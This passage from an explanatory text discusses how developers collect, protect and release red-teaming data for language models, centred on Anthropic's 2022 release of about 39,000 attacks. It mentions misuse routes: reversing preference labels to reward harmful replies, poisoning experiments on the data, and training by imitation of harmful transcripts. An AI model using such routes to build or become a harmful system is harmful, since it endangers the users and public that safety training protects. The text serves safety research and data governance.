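3. A second classifier checks each reply before it appears on the screen, which also spares the contributor from reading it.
4. If something gets through, the contributor reports it with a button and doesn't copy it or take a screenshot. A small trained team then follows a procedure that lawyers have approved, including any duty to report the material or preserve it.

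The developer can still teach the assistant to refuse by writing plain requests that contain no abusive detail and pairing them with good refusals, so nobody has to produce the harmful answer. This data is less varied than data from free-form attacks, and the developer will know less about how the assistant behaves when someone tries to get around its refusals on the subject where a failure would be worst.

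Dangerous technical detail, such as a working method for making a chemical weapon, needs different handling. Experts may have good reasons to elicit it, and a preference model can't learn to tell a harmless overview from usable instructions without examples. But any instructions that are stored could be stolen. A developer can limit this work to vetted specialists on a closed system, keep the full text there, and send other staff only a score and a short description. General red-teamers can stop as soon as a reply becomes specific and pass the conversation to a specialist.

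The same principle applies to ordinary transcripts. People who judge replies need the conversation but not the contributor's name or payment details. Staff who investigate trolls need to know which messages came from the same account, but they can tell this from a code assigned to each account. The developer can store the list linking codes to names separately, record who opens it, and delete it after paying everyone and finishing checks on their work.

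### Anthropic's decision to publish

In August 2022, Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks except those its filter removed. Each record contains the conversation, the red-teamer's plan and success rating, the type and size of the model, and a preference model's score for harm. It also includes the red-teamer's identifying code and platform (Upwork or Mechanical Turk).

The code lets outside researchers check whether a result depends on a few prolific contributors, but it also links everything each person wrote. Ganguli and colleagues state that nobody could identify individuals from the data. That is probably true of most contributors, but it is a strong claim about people who wrote hundreds of conversations, particularly the 17 from Upwork. Giving each person a new code for every small batch of attacks would have reduced the risk of identification, though it would have made prolific contributors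 harder to study.

The researchers listed arguments for and against releasing the dataset. They hoped publishing it would encourage a habit of sharing failures, and they expected others to use the data to build safety classifiers and automated attacks. Facebook had already released its smaller Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, which other researchers were using widely. Cost was another reason to publish, since few universities could have afforded to repeat the project. Anthropic paid the workers at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total to at least $600,000.

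The researchers noted that publishing the data could upset readers, expose any remaining personal details, and show attackers weaknesses in models already in use. Critics could also pick out the worst replies to embarrass the company. The most serious objection was that someone could use the data to train a harmful model. This would be easy, because reversing every label would train a preference model to reward the more harmful reply. Two months earlier, an independent researcher had trained a model called GPT-4chan on hateful posts from a message board, which showed that one person could build a harmful model from public data.

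Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and people at three companies that were deploying language models, then decided that the benefits of releasing the dataset outweighed the risks. They were uneasy about making the decision largely alone and wanted a neutral forum where developers could discuss such questions.

Outsiders know much of what they do about the data's faults because Anthropic released it. The audits of its labels and Rando and Tramèr's poisoning experiments all depended on the public comparisons. GPT-4chan also weakens the main objection to releasing it a little, since its maker didn't need red-team data. But the models of 2022 knew far less than today's, and their bad advice was often useless. A similar collection from a 2026 model could contain instructions that work, so the 2022 decision is a poor precedent for publishing one in full.

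### How others can reuse the data

The dataset's page carries a warning against training an assistant to imitate the conversations, because this is likely to produce a harmful model. Red-teamers always continued from the more harmful reply, so the transcripts contain only the replies that a preference model learns to score lower. A model trained by imitation would learn to write those replies.

The Aurora-M team, which released an open multilingual model in 2024, avoided this problem when it reused Anthropic's data for safety training. The team kept only the first human request from each selected conversation and discarded the old model's replies. This left a set of harmful requests that the team could pair with safe answers.

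Keeping only the first message of each conversation is a safe way to reuse the data, but it removes the record of how red-teamers reacted to refusals, changed tactics or built up to a request over several turns, which is much of what made the data valuable. A developer could instead keep all of the person's messages and have a current model write new replies, though the later messages may not fit those replies.

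### Open, gated or withheld

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can download the data, audit it and build on it | The developer can't take it back or control its use |
| Gated | People can use the data after they identify themselves or accept conditions | Approved users can leak it, and refusals may exclude critics |
| Withheld | People can read only the developer's own summary | Nobody outside can check the labels or the claims |

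Developers can require approval for access, ask users to accept conditions, or do both. Zhao and colleagues put the toxic WildChat conversations in a separate version that requires approval, and Zheng and colleagues ask people to accept conditions before they download LMSYS-Chat-1M. Conditions can forbid users to identify anyone in the data, which gives developers grounds to act against those who try, but they won't stop a determined person who has already downloaded the file.

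In 2026 the leading companies mostly withhold their data. Anthropic's 2022 collection is still public, but the company's recent system cards, like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, report red-teaming results without the conversations behind them. Some of this secrecy is justified because the conversations can contain private information or dangerous details. Ganguli and colleagues gave another reason companies might withhold data, which is that releasing it can embarrass them, and expected this problem to grow as models became more capable.

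A developer could publish more without releasing everything. It could release the task instructions, the number of attacks on each subject and the rate of agreement between reviewers, since these contain no personal details or dangerous instructions. After careful filtering, it could also publish attacks meant to elicit insults, prejudice and bad everyday advice. Approved auditors could study the rest on the developer's own computers, where they could check a random sample of labels but not take copies away. Attacks are also safer to publish once the developer has retired the model they targeted and confirmed that they no longer work on its successors.
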